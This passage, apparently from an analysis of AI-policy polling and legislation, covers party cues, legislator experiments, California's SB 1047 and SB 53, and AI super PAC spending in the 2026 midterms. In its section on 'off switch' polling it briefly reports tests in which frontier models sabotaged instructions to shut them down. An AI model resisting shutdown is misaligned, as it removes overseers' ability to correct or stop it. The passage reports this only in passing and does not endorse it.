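The first and last proposals both promised that data centers would not raise electricity prices. Support for the Republican proposal was 80 points lower among Harris voters and 51 points higher among Trump voters than support for the other. The party label probably explains much of this, but one proposal was also compulsory and the other voluntary. Content mattered to Trump voters too. They were 20 points more favorable to making companies pay for their power than to a pause, though both proposals had a Democratic label.

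The labelled poll found 58% support for the pause, but it had no version without the labels, so it can't measure their effect. The pause is an idea from the political left, and Trump voters might have disliked it without the labels. A poll by the news outlet Heatmap found a similar majority for a nationwide halt to new data centers. Labels can push the parties apart while barely changing total support, but these two polls can't show whether that happened here.

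Trump's name may have increased Republican support for government testing of AI. In May 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favors AI regulation, published a Morning Consult poll of 750 Republican voters. After being told that Trump was considering a plan for federal tests of advanced AI for national security risks before release, 76% supported the plan. A month later, the AI Policy Institute asked about having government experts test for such risks, and 65% of Republicans were in favor.

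The 11-point difference may be partly due to Trump's name, but the wording and samples also differed. The first poll asked its question right after asking how worried people were about terrorists and hostile governments exploiting AI. In the same poll, 85% supported independent audits of AI companies in a question that didn't mention Trump, so most Republicans evidently did not need his approval to support oversight.

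In Toscano and Stone's election experiment, supporting laws that make AI companies liable for harm to children helped candidates of both parties. This is useful evidence about AI as an election issue, but it doesn't show how party cues change support for a policy, because the experiment attached parties to candidates rather than policies.

The same survey included statements about AI from well-known people, such as Republican senator Josh Hawley and former White House adviser David Sacks, without naming them. Hawley's statement that AI is "against the working man" got 44% agreement, and Sacks's call to remove red tape got 35%. Showing the names to a random half of respondents could have tested whether Republicans who agreed with Hawley's criticism changed their minds when they learned that the call to remove red tape came from Sacks.

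#### Political messages without a party

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Participants were randomly assigned to read one of three invented political statements about AI and automation, or to a control group that read none. The optimistic statement promised new jobs and policies to promote the technology. The pessimistic one predicted job losses and promised to protect workers, and the balanced one combined the two.

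In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. People who already had positive beliefs about the technology responded more to the pessimistic statement, and people with negative beliefs responded more to the optimistic one, so the statements brought opinions closer together.

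The optimistic and balanced statements made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition. Across the experiment, almost 43% said they would sign one, but only about 3% did.

Battiston and colleagues call this "politicizing AI" and suggest it helps explain why parties have avoided the subject. But none of the statements came from a named party or politician, so the experiment shows how people respond to competing political arguments about AI, not to party cues. A party cue gives people a reason to reject the other side's argument before considering it. The same pessimistic statement might have divided the two sides if Harris or Trump had made it.

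In a trial registered in August 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, Wang (2026) planned to have some participants think about their economic identity and others about their cultural identity before giving opinions on AI policy. The trial has no party cue, so it won't show how party cues change support. The registry has posted no results. With 600 to 800 participants, the trial could reliably detect a difference between groups only if it was at least about a quarter of a standard deviation.

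### If party leaders take opposite sides

Republican voters have received mixed signals about AI. Trump has resisted slowing its development but has also called for some safeguards. In the Morning Consult poll of Republican voters, 71% sided with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's promise to make sure "things stay safe", and 12% with Sacks's wish to "let the private sector cook". Voters who hear both views from their own party can choose the one they already prefer. They agree with Democrats while the cues conflict, but we can infer little from this about what they would think if Republican leaders united against a bill.

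Party cues can change opinions that people already hold. Kashner and Stalinski cite a study that surveyed the same voters before and after New Zealand's referendum on changing its flag became a party issue. Some voters turned against a position they had backed in order to match their party leader. Kashner and Stalinski also cite research finding that party endorsements have larger effects on issues where the parties have already polarized. If that applies to AI, the modest effect of party cues today could grow as the parties move further apart on the issue.

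Some evidence suggests that Republican voters would resist party cues against AI regulation. Trump voters, for example, opposed blocking state AI laws through the defense bill. Dean Ball, who led the writing of the administration's AI Action Plan, told POLITICO in May 2026 that Republican voters were "not buying this idea that no regulation is the optimal outcome". But it is easier for voters to resist the president's general preference for light regulation than a campaign against a particular bill.

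If one party's leaders campaign against a bill, they could end agreement between the parties even though most people nationally still support it. Suppose 80% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans support a testing rule, and Republican leaders then persuade 30% of all Republicans to switch from support to opposition. If the two parties are the same size and Democrats don't move, total support falls from 78% to 63%, which is still a comfortable majority, but support among Republicans falls to 46%.

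## What moves legislators

Most framing experiments test members of the public, who give an opinion on a bill within minutes of first hearing about it. Legislators have staff to summarize the bill, party leaders who want their vote, lobbyists on both sides, and sometimes years of exposure to the subject. By the time they vote, they have probably heard every frame either side can think of. They may also have a weaker preference for safety over innovation, as highly educated, high-income professionals did in the seven-country experiment.

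However, legislators often know less about a bill than one might expect. In 2009, the legal scholar Brian Christopher Jones, who also ran the Scottish experiment on bill titles, interviewed 49 legislators, staff, officials and journalists in and around Congress and the British and Scottish parliaments. Most of them thought legislators had no time to read every bill (Jones 2013, *Don't Be Silly*). A congresswoman said that most legislators "rarely read the entirety of a bill", and a chief of staff called reading bills "mostly a staff thing". Legislators rely instead on briefings, lobby groups, party whips and colleagues who know the subject.

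Legislators, like voters, often judge a bill by someone else's description. But they usually get several descriptions, know who wrote each one, and can ask questions. That should make them harder to sway with a single phrase, though whoever writes the briefing still has plenty of influence.

### Stories and facts by email

The most direct experiment on how legislators respond to messages about AI took place in late 2021. Schiff and Schiff, two political scientists at Purdue University, worked with a nonpartisan think tank to email about 7,300 U.S. state legislators. Each legislator received one of six messages, chosen at random. The emails also promoted an AI webinar for state legislators.

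Some messages told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of a facial recognition error, or the growing competition between the United States and China. Others gave neutral expert information with a fact sheet. A control message only described the think tank and linked to its website.

Schiff and Schiff counted legislators as engaged if they clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Stories raised engagement by 30% compared with the control message, and expert information worked about equally well. The increase is relative, so if 10% of legislators had engaged with the control message, 13% would have engaged with a story.

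Some messages also emphasized economics and international competition, while others emphasized social and ethical problems. Both kinds did equally well with legislators of either party. The legislators were deciding whether to click on an email, not choosing between safety and innovation, so this result doesn't contradict the public's preference for safety.

The experiment shows that a story can get a legislator's attention as well as a fact sheet can, but it doesn't show that either one changes the legislator's views or vote. A legislator might click on a story about a wrongful arrest to prepare a defense of facial recognition, and staff may have done some of the clicking.

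The date also matters, because the emails went out a year before ChatGPT's release, when many legislators had heard little about AI. Engagement was higher in states that had not yet passed AI legislation, which suggests that the messages appealed most where the subject was new. That is now true in few places. Engagement was also higher in legislatures with more staff and resources, so the legislators who most needed the information were less likely to look at it.

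### Briefings that changed positions

An earlier experiment measured what legislators did about actual bills, although the bills concerned veterans, not AI. For *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, Zelizer (2018) arranged for a staff member of a state legislature's veterans' caucus to brief legislators one at a time, presenting nonpartisan technical research on randomly selected bills.

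Briefings raised cosponsorship, in which legislators formally add their names to a bill, by 60% over the usual rate. Most briefings were favorable, but for one bill, the staff member criticized a drafting flaw. Legislators who received the briefing on that bill were less likely to cosponsor it and less likely to vote for it. This is rare experimental evidence of an effect on real votes, but it comes from a single bill. Because the briefing pointed out a real defect, the result is evidence about information more than about framing.

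The briefings persuaded legislators who were already inclined to support a bill, but not those who were unlikely to support it. They also had the largest effects when the briefer and the legislator were similar. If the same is true of AI bills, a good briefing could win a bill many new cosponsors from one party and hardly any from the other, which would make it look more partisan.

Theories of cue-taking hold that busy legislators follow colleagues who know more about a subject. They assume that information changes the position of at least those better-informed colleagues, and Zelizer's results support that assumption. Jones's interviews suggest that cue-taking is common. One Conservative British MP described reading a briefing on a bill and then talking to senior colleagues who understood it better. A frame may therefore need to persuade only a few specialists in each party.

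### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Lack of information is probably a bigger problem for AI bills than for veterans' bills. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, cities and townships in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Across the two surveys, 52% said they would feel inadequately informed making decisions about AI, and 30% said they would feel adequately informed.

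Their support for regulation rose sharply between the surveys:

| "AI should be regulated by the government" | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All officials | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

The wording was the same in both years, so it can't explain the rise. ChatGPT came out between the surveys, and Hatz and colleagues think further advances in AI will probably also produce jumps in support. However, they had no control group and could not rule out other influences. Even so, the 18-point rise in a year is much larger than the 3 points that might separate two phrases, so events may matter much more to officials than wording.

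The gap between the parties halved, from 32 points to 16, but Democrats and Republicans still agreed more about AI's likely effects than about what to do. Support also depended on the policy. 80% of officials supported stricter data privacy rules and 72% supported rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair, while 58% opposed a universal basic income as a response to AI. These officials don't vote on state or federal laws, and 57% thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years.

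### Four triggers of party conflict

Officials of both parties can worry about the same technology and still split over a bill. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, looked for the point at which this happens in state legislatures. They identified four possible triggers:

- **The definition of the problem.** Legislators from both parties might agree that an AI system is too secretive but disagree about whether it is racist.
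- **The policy tool.** A duty to notify people divides the parties less than a new regulator or strict government rules.
- **The people involved.** A contest between business groups and civil rights groups tends to divide legislators by party, while testimony from academics may not.
- **The policy area.** A bill can inherit old quarrels from subjects such as policing or insurance. Sponsors may therefore try to attach it to a less divisive area, a strategy that Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping".

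Only the first is framing in the strict sense. The second changes the law itself, and the third is closer to a party cue.

Some of the evidence comes from a survey of state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022. Of the 7,355 invited, 129 took part.

| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Social and ethical risks of AI are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support privacy legislation | 70% | 61% |
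| Prefer formal government regulation to softer oversight | 67% | 38% |
| Risks of police use of AI outweigh the benefits | 51% | 18% |
| Risks of autonomous weapons outweigh the benefits | 65% | 29% |

The survey included only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so the margin of error on a gap between the parties is roughly 18 points. The large gaps over regulation, policing and weapons are probably real. The similar answers on risks and privacy are weaker evidence of agreement, since the survey could easily have missed a true difference of 15 points. Fewer than 2% of legislators responded, none of them from California or Texas, and respondents were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues.

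#### How an Idaho bill lost its opponents

In 2019, Idaho's legislature considered a bill on pretrial risk assessment software, which estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. The sponsor, Republican representative Greg Chaney, wanted such tools to be open to public inspection and shown to be free of bias.

At the committee hearing, supporters warned that the software could let in racial bias. Representative Hartgen, an opponent, replied that the tools did not consider race or nationality. A representative of the state's criminal defense attorneys also opposed the bill, arguing that the existing bail system was unfair because it depended on money, and that bias in algorithms was only "a theoretical potential problem". On this view, the bill would block a reform that might correct a real injustice.

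Chaney then changed his argument, saying the main concern was that nobody could tell how much weight the software gave to each factor. Jeff Clayton of the American Bail Coalition, a trade group of bail insurers, agreed that transparency was the most important part, whether or not anyone could solve the problem of racial bias. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid decisions, which interested some legislators who had opposed the bill. The debate had widened from criminal justice to include any government use of software that the government can't explain.

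The bill narrowly passed the committee. Chaney agreed to amend it, and the amendment removed the requirement to show that the tools were free of bias. The final version required companies to open their documents to the public, with no exception for trade secrets, and Idaho's Republican-dominated legislature passed it unanimously.

The new definition of the problem allowed people who didn't believe the software was racist to support the bill. But the bill changed along with the argument, so this was not a pure framing effect. Some opponents may have objected to the bias requirement because they doubted anyone could meet it, and would have voted for the amended bill whatever Chaney said about it. The bail insurers, who lose business if courts release more people without bail, helped draft and amend the bill, and a Republican legislature might have listened to them however the bill was framed.

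#### Illinois and Colorado

In 2019, both parties in Illinois supported a law requiring employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyze video interviews. Two years later, a small group of Republicans voted against an amendment requiring some employers to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires. The amendment addressed racial bias rather than privacy, and it required reporting rather than notice, so it's hard to tell which difference lost their votes.

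Colorado is a better comparison because the same legislature considered two bills a year apart. A 2021 bill on insurance pricing required companies to test their own systems for discrimination and report the results. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce, among others, opposed it or asked for major changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. The bill passed on a party-line vote.

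The 2022 bill paused new purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools. Some of the Republicans who had spoken out against the insurance bill supported this one, although it was a stronger measure. Six academics gave spoken or written testimony in favor, and only two witnesses opposed the bill, one of them from the facial recognition company Clearview AI. Legislators discussed racial discrimination as one of several problems, so a Republican could support the bill for another reason.

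If only the strength of the rules mattered, the facial recognition bill should have been the more partisan of the two. The comparison suggests that the definition of the problem and the groups involved also mattered. But the facial recognition bill restricted the government rather than private insurers, which may have been enough for some Republicans to support it.

All these bills became law, so the cases can't show how often party conflict stops a bill from passing. The four triggers are also so broad that a researcher could find at least one behind almost any party-line vote. Using them to predict votes on new bills would be a harder test. Jacobson and colleagues also point out that AI developers now lobby in a more coordinated way than Clearview did.

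### Whose concerns Congress repeats

*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) provides evidence about what members of Congress choose to discuss. It compared 4.9 million public Twitter posts tagged "#AI" with 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress, all from 2017 to 2019, and used keywords to identify posts about innovation, ethics or international competition.

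Members of Congress posted more about AI when the public did. An increase of one standard deviation in public posts went with 22% more posts from members that week, or about 1.5 posts above the usual 6.7. The same increase in members' posts went with only about 2% more public posts.

The increase in congressional posts was 20% for innovation, 13% for ethics and 4% for competition, and only the increase for innovation was statistically significant. Schiff concludes that the public has no special influence on Congress's attention to ethics. That seems right, but the results don't show that Congress listens to the public on innovation and not on ethics. The difference between 20% and 13% could easily be due to chance, and it amounts to a fraction of a post per week.

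Over the three years, the share of posts about AI that discussed ethics rose from almost none to around half among members of Congress, but only from 5 or 6% to about 8% among the public. Members must have picked up much of their interest in ethics elsewhere, perhaps from experts, advocacy groups or the news. People who tag their posts "#AI" are an unrepresentative sample of the public, and many probably work in technology. Schiff warns that outside events could have influenced both sets of posts. A post, like a click on an email, is also only a sign of attention.

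### What insiders say about bill names

*From the Innocuous to the Evocative* also reports that five of eight congressional insiders Jones interviewed in 2009 said an evocative title did or might help decide whether a bill became law. Both members of Congress in the group were sure it did, and the less certain answers came from staff.

Yet three quarters of the insiders who answered another question said that names very rarely affected their own or their office's votes. People can sincerely deny being influenced and still be wrong, as participants were in Geoffrey Cohen's experiments on party cues.

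The two answers could both be true, because a title can put pressure on a legislator who isn't fooled by it. One congressman said that "you hurt yourself" politically by voting against a bill with a name like the USA PATRIOT Act. A journalist pointed out that the name could appear in an attack ad at the next election. Titles may also matter before the vote. A House staffer thought a name was most useful while sponsors were gathering support, and that the vote itself depended more on substance.

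A catchy title can also backfire. One British member of parliament had come to expect bills with sensational or populist names to be weak in substance, and said he had voted against bills he considered posturing.

This testimony is weak evidence of how many votes a title can change. Eight people are too few to represent Congress, and none had seen the same bill go through under two names. Half of the legislative insiders interviewed in Scotland also thought that titles could affect a bill's chances, even though the Scottish Parliament doesn't allow promotional ones. They may have been expressing a general belief about language rather than something they had observed. Jones notes the gap between what people say and what they do, and describes the British and Scottish research as exploratory in *Do short bill titles matter?* (2012).

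In a later article, *SCOTUS Short Title Turmoil*, Jones (2013) says only that lawmakers "may be" right to think that a memorable title helps a bill pass. He adds that junior staff often have the job of inventing the title, which would be surprising if members thought that many votes depended on it. But a junior staffer also had the job of naming the USA PATRIOT Act.

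## Whether framing changes which safety measures become law

If wording changes how many people support a bill, it could also change which bills politicians choose to introduce. The argument that framing distorts policy in this way has four steps:

1. Some safety measures are easier to describe attractively than others.
2. Those measures do better in polls.
3. Politicians choose measures that do well in polls.
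4. Measures that might reduce more risk, but are harder to describe, get left out.

Some safety measures are easier to describe than others. "Off switch" takes two words, while it takes a sentence to explain that outside auditors would check whether a company follows its own safety plan. In focus groups in the summer of 2026, Engagious found that conservatives were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation" in general, because they distrusted bureaucracy. But some demanding measures are also easy to describe. For example, pollsters can compare safety tests before release to the approval of new drugs, which most people already understand.

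The evidence that attractive measures poll better is mixed. *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports an October 2026 poll in which a Republican pollster's firm asked about ten measures.

| Measure | Iowa (501 voters) | Ohio (504 voters) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the most dangerous AI out of enemy hands | 94% | 93% |
| Stronger parental controls | 90% | 93% |
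| Government safety tests before release | 85% | 87% |
| Chatbots must say that they are AI | 81% | 85% |
| Bans on chatbot relationships with minors and on self-harm instructions | 73–77% | 73–77% |

The two most popular measures are simple enough to state in a slogan. But government testing, a fairly technical measure, had more support than two bans on harms that are easy to picture. The measures are different policies, so wording is only one possible reason for the ranking. Because every measure has at least 73% support, politicians also have little reason to choose between them based on popularity. The polling firm didn't say in its memo who paid for the survey.

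The last step is the hardest to test because nobody has measured how much risk any of these measures would remove. Even if the other steps are true, people would be no less safe if the popular measures happened to be the useful ones.

### When a frame can remove a majority

In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, support for oversight ranged from 78% to 59%, and support for banning local data centers fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative changed. Neither gap is a pure framing effect, but both are 19 points, and only the data center ban lost its majority, because its support started lower.

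A frame that lowers support by d points can remove a majority only if support starts between 50% and 50% + d. The effects measured for AI so far are much smaller than 19 points. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, the most effective political statement changed support for government intervention by 6.7 points. The table subtracts 7 points from support for several measures in the AI Policy Institute survey, each presented with arguments for and against it.

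| Measure | Support | After a 7-point loss |
|---|---|---|
| Companies must test the most powerful systems before release | 71% | 64% |
| Cybersecurity requirements for AI developers | 70% | 63% |
| Protection for whistleblowers at AI companies | 69% | 62% |
| Export controls on AI software and hardware | 64% | 57% |
| A permanent legal basis for the federal center that tests AI | 64% | 57% |
| Government experts test models for national security risks | 59% | 52% |
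| Shared safety standards with other countries | 55% | 48% |

Only international standards would lose majority support. Even if everyone who stopped supporting them became an opponent, supporters would still outnumber opponents 48% to 33%.

Bans and pauses are more vulnerable to framing because their majorities are smaller. The Center for American Progress found 58% support for a pause on new data centers, and a 7-point loss would cut support for the local ban from 57% to 50%. But the alternative offered can matter far more than how a ban is described, since support for the temporary ban on more powerful AI differed by 42 points depending on the alternative. Opponents of a ban would therefore probably gain more by proposing a milder law than by giving the ban a frightening name.

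Most laws also don't depend on majority public support alone, so a frame can lose a bill the few votes it needs even if most people still support it. A bill in the US Senate usually needs 60 of 100 votes to end debate, a governor can veto a popular bill, and a Republican legislator may care mainly about Republican voters, only 49% of whom supported international standards.

Ballot measures are different because voters decide directly. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that the side opposing data centers won 40 of 41 local contests in November 2026. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed development and rejected 13 that would have helped it. A ballot measure usually offers only yes or no, without a middle option of regulation, so it resembles the poll question on which the ban did well. The contests also took place where data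 centers were already controversial, so they don't show how a national ban would do.

### One phrase for several policies

The most popular statement in the institute's survey was that there should be a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems, with 86% agreeing and 6% disagreeing. The statement didn't specify how the switch would work, who would control it or when they could use it.

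In its report on the survey, the AI Policy Institute describes three places where such control could operate:

- **Chips.** The government could control access to the specialized hardware that frontier models need, for example through licenses.
- **The deployed model.** The company could cut off customers' access, restrict what the model can do, or apply smaller corrections before a full shutdown.
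- **The data center.** Someone could disconnect the power or the network.

These would be very different laws. A chip license affects manufacturers and buyers before anyone has built a model, while a duty to cut off access affects a company that already has millions of customers. Giving officials the power to disconnect a data center would raise the question of whether a president could use it against a company he disliked. Neither cutting off access nor disconnecting a data center would stop a copy of the model running on computers in another country.

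Support for the phrase could therefore be much higher than support for any one bill. If each person who agreed with the phrase would accept only one of the three bills, and they divided evenly, each bill would have about 29% support (86 ÷ 3). If they would all accept all three bills, each would have 86%. Actual support is probably somewhere in between, and a pollster could measure it by asking about each bill separately.

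Engineers cannot currently deliver "guaranteed" shutdown. The institute itself cites tests in which frontier models sabotaged instructions to shut them down, and it describes reliable shutdown as an open research problem. A law could require companies to attempt reliable shutdown, or to show that their method works under stated conditions, but few campaigners would use such qualified wording in a slogan.

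Still, people who disagree about AI's risks can support the same vaguely worded measure. Engagious asked focus groups about a "kill switch" that companies would use in a crisis, along with five other measures, including government tests and incident reports. Participants supported all six whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. If that is true of voters in general, a sponsor can propose a shutdown rule without first persuading them that AI could cause extinction. It is harder to specify the rule in the bill.

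### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California is the best test of whether framing decides which safety measures become law. Senator Wiener's SB 1047 and SB 53 both addressed catastrophic harm from frontier models. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later.

| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Official name | Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act |
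| Safety plan | Write, publish and follow one | Write, publish and follow one |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Usually report within 15 days |
| Models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Illegal to release | No such ban |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

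SB 53 kept most of the duties to disclose information and dropped the rules that could have stopped a release or made a company prove its compliance to an outsider. A July 2025 version would have required outside audits starting in 2030, but Wiener removed that requirement before the final vote.

The bills' descriptions changed along with their contents. The first bill's name referred to safety, security and innovation, and the second's referred only to transparency. Wiener presented SB 53 as following the advice of an expert group that Newsom had set up after the veto, and it is harder for a governor to veto a bill that follows his own experts' advice. The group had recommended public disclosure, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers under the motto "trust but verify".

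The stronger rules that this easily defended idea replaced were also popular, so the change fits the distortion argument less well than it first appears to. Every part of SB 1047 that the AI Policy Institute asked about separately had majority support. The bill that Newsom vetoed required companies to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of their models, which is close to the off switch that 86% of voters later endorsed. If politicians had been choosing measures by their poll numbers, a shutdown rule should have been among the last they dropped.

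Industry opposition explains more of the change from SB 1047 to SB 53 than Newsom's stated reason for the veto does. He said that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller ones might be just as dangerous, but SB 53 also concentrates on the largest developers. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. Several of the largest developers had also promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety plans, so the new law burdened them less than audits or a ban on risky releases would have.

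New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it much closer to SB 53. Two governors ended up with similar laws under quite different names, which suggests they were responding to something other than the names.

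Wording may still have made a marginal difference. The California Chamber of Commerce's misleading description of SB 1047 as a burden on small startups may have made it politically easier for Newsom to veto the bill. Judging how much this mattered would require evidence about whether he would have signed the same bill without that campaign.

### Why child-safety and deepfake laws passed first

Bills against specific harms have done better than bills on testing, licensing and liability. The TAKE IT DOWN Act on intimate deepfakes passed the House of Representatives by 409 votes to 2. In October 2025, Newsom signed SB 243, which requires companion chatbot companies to have safeguards for children and suicidal users. A 2023 proposal by senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley to license developers of advanced AI never became law, and the FRONTIER Act was still a proposal at the end of November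 2026.

One possible explanation is that these laws were framed around victims. Another is that they require much less of AI developers. The deepfake law punishes people who publish the images and gives websites 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. Meta, Google and other technology companies supported it. A licensing law would let the government refuse a company permission to build its main product, and the company would object to that even if the law were framed around victims.

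Two California bills help separate the explanations, because both aimed to protect children from companion chatbots and reached Newsom at the same time. SB 243 required safeguards. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064, saying that AB 1064 could amount to a total ban for minors. The threat was the same in both bills, so it can't explain the different outcomes. The most likely explanation is how much each bill restricted.

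The Iowa and Ohio poll also suggests that public opinion alone doesn't determine which measures pass first. Voters preferred government testing to a ban on chatbot relationships with minors, but legislatures have been quicker to pass laws on chatbots and children.

These easier laws could use up legislators' attention for AI or get them used to regulating it. At a webinar after the midterms that Mills describes, Nick Penniman of the political reform group Issue One said he understood "the idea of starting with kids" but thought there was too little time to regulate issue by issue. He wanted product liability rules and a federal agency to evaluate systems before release. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily thought existing liability law could handle some specific harms but not existential risk. Neither offered evidence that child-safety laws had delayed anything else. In California,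 at least, the legislature passed SB 53 and SB 243 in the same session.

### Lobbying, cost, law and low salience

The rival explanation is that wording hardly affects which measures become law. In this view, companies lobby hardest against the rules that cost them most, legislators give way because few voters are watching, and courts strike down some of the rules that pass. Legislators then don't have to act on the opinions that polls measure.

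President Trump's December order against state AI laws is a clear example of a politician acting against a large majority on AI. In *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) point out that more than 70% of likely voters in a May 2025 survey wanted state and federal regulators to have a role in AI policy. They call the order a key priority of the industry. Their article is an opinion piece, and its claim that the order "neutered" the states goes too far, since states have kept passing AI laws.

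Legal limits also apply whatever a law is called. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down two California laws against election deepfakes, one because it conflicted with federal protections for websites and the other on free speech grounds. Federal preemption could override other state laws.

AI has had low salience, meaning it has mattered little to people when they vote or judge politicians. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports that AI ranked last of 13 issues in a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who campaigns for AI safety, founded the group that commissioned the poll. The group would presumably have preferred a higher ranking, which makes the result more believable. After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked what had driven people's votes, and AI came last, at 1%.

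CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) seems to contradict this, because over half of voters in its exit polls called data centers a major factor. But voters can call many issues major factors, while a question about what drove their vote makes them weigh issues against each other. Data centers are also more immediate than AI policy, and people can oppose them because they worry about electricity or water.

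Suppose that 1% of voters decide on AI alone, and that they split on mandatory standards as the institute's respondents did, with 78% in favor and 8% against. A candidate who opposes the standards would lose 0.78% of the electorate and gain 0.08%, a net disadvantage of about 0.7 points. That could decide a very close race, but in most districts a legislator would have more reason to fear a well-funded opponent.

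People who pay little attention to an issue are probably easier to sway with a new description, and legislators can more safely ignore them. Large framing effects in polls therefore often occur on issues where the polls have little influence on the law.

Framing is still relevant, because lobbyists use frames too, and a campaign can try to raise an issue's salience. Sanders and Schneier recommended roughly that in March 2026. They thought the debate over humans versus machines had "limited political salience" and that a populist message about economic elites would do better.

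### The 2026 midterm campaigns

Two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, campaigned over AI in 2026. Leading the Future, whose donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

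Many of their ads had nothing to do with AI policy. Their biggest fight was the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan, where Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. One ad attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a technology company that works with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). According to a CNN report by Wright, the narrator said that "ICE is powered by Bores' tech", although a co-founder of Palantir was among the people behind Leading the Future. Public First's affiliate warned in a reply quoted by NBC News that "right-wing billionaires" were trying to buy the seat.

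The Texas Tribune (2026) found the same pattern in Texas, where an ad funded by the AI industry for the Republican candidate Chris Gober didn't mention AI. Leading the Future had a separate group for arguing about policy, Build American AI, which planned to run issue ads in favor of federal rather than state regulation (Axios, *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*, 2025).

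Candidates and their allies talked about the industry more than the super PACs did. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races in which Democratic campaigns or their allies ran ads on holding technology companies accountable, compared with two such ads from 2020 to 2024. The most common themes were the cost of living and corruption, though some ads called for pauses on data centers, warned of AI's dangers or promised to protect children. Tech Oversight campaigns against the big technology companies and hoped Democrats would adopt this message, so its count may be too high.

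Other counts support the trend, at least for data centers. More than 700 candidates ran digital ads about them, according to Greenwood's *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads* (2026). MediaPost's *Midterm Spending Surges For Ads Targeting Candidates Supporting Data Centers* (2026) reports that television ads on the subject had aired 15,000 times by early September, at a cost of $7.6 million. But AI was still a minor subject overall. Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) found that the top issues in federal campaigns were the cost of living and taxes.

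#### Whether the ads worked

There is no good evidence that the ads changed votes, because nobody randomly assigned voters or districts to see them. The results are also hard to interpret. Bores lost, but Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) notes that the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on data centers. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before the attacks made him famous. The attacks may have had that effect, but Public First's $15 million is another obvious explanation for his rise.

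In the general election, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". The nickname may have helped Andrews, but Democrats were winning all over the country. White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. A national swing to the Democrats could explain much of that record, whatever the ads contained.

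High win rates can be just as misleading. White (2026) shows in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the cryptocurrency group Fairshake could advertise a success rate of about 92% because most of its candidates were favorites. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, and 10 of the 18 competitive races. Leading the Future also put most of its general election money into safe seats. Shortly before the election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

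The ads may have been aimed more at politicians than at voters. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), White suggests that a major purpose was to send a message to other candidates who might take a position on AI regulation. An ad about immigration enforcement can send that message just as well as one about AI, because legislators will know who paid for it and why. If White is right, the campaign could influence AI laws without changing any voter's opinion of them. Political pressure hasn't deterred every legislator, though. Utah Republican Doug Fiefia won a state senate seat after the White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill, and said he would continue working on AI policy.

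### The case for framing

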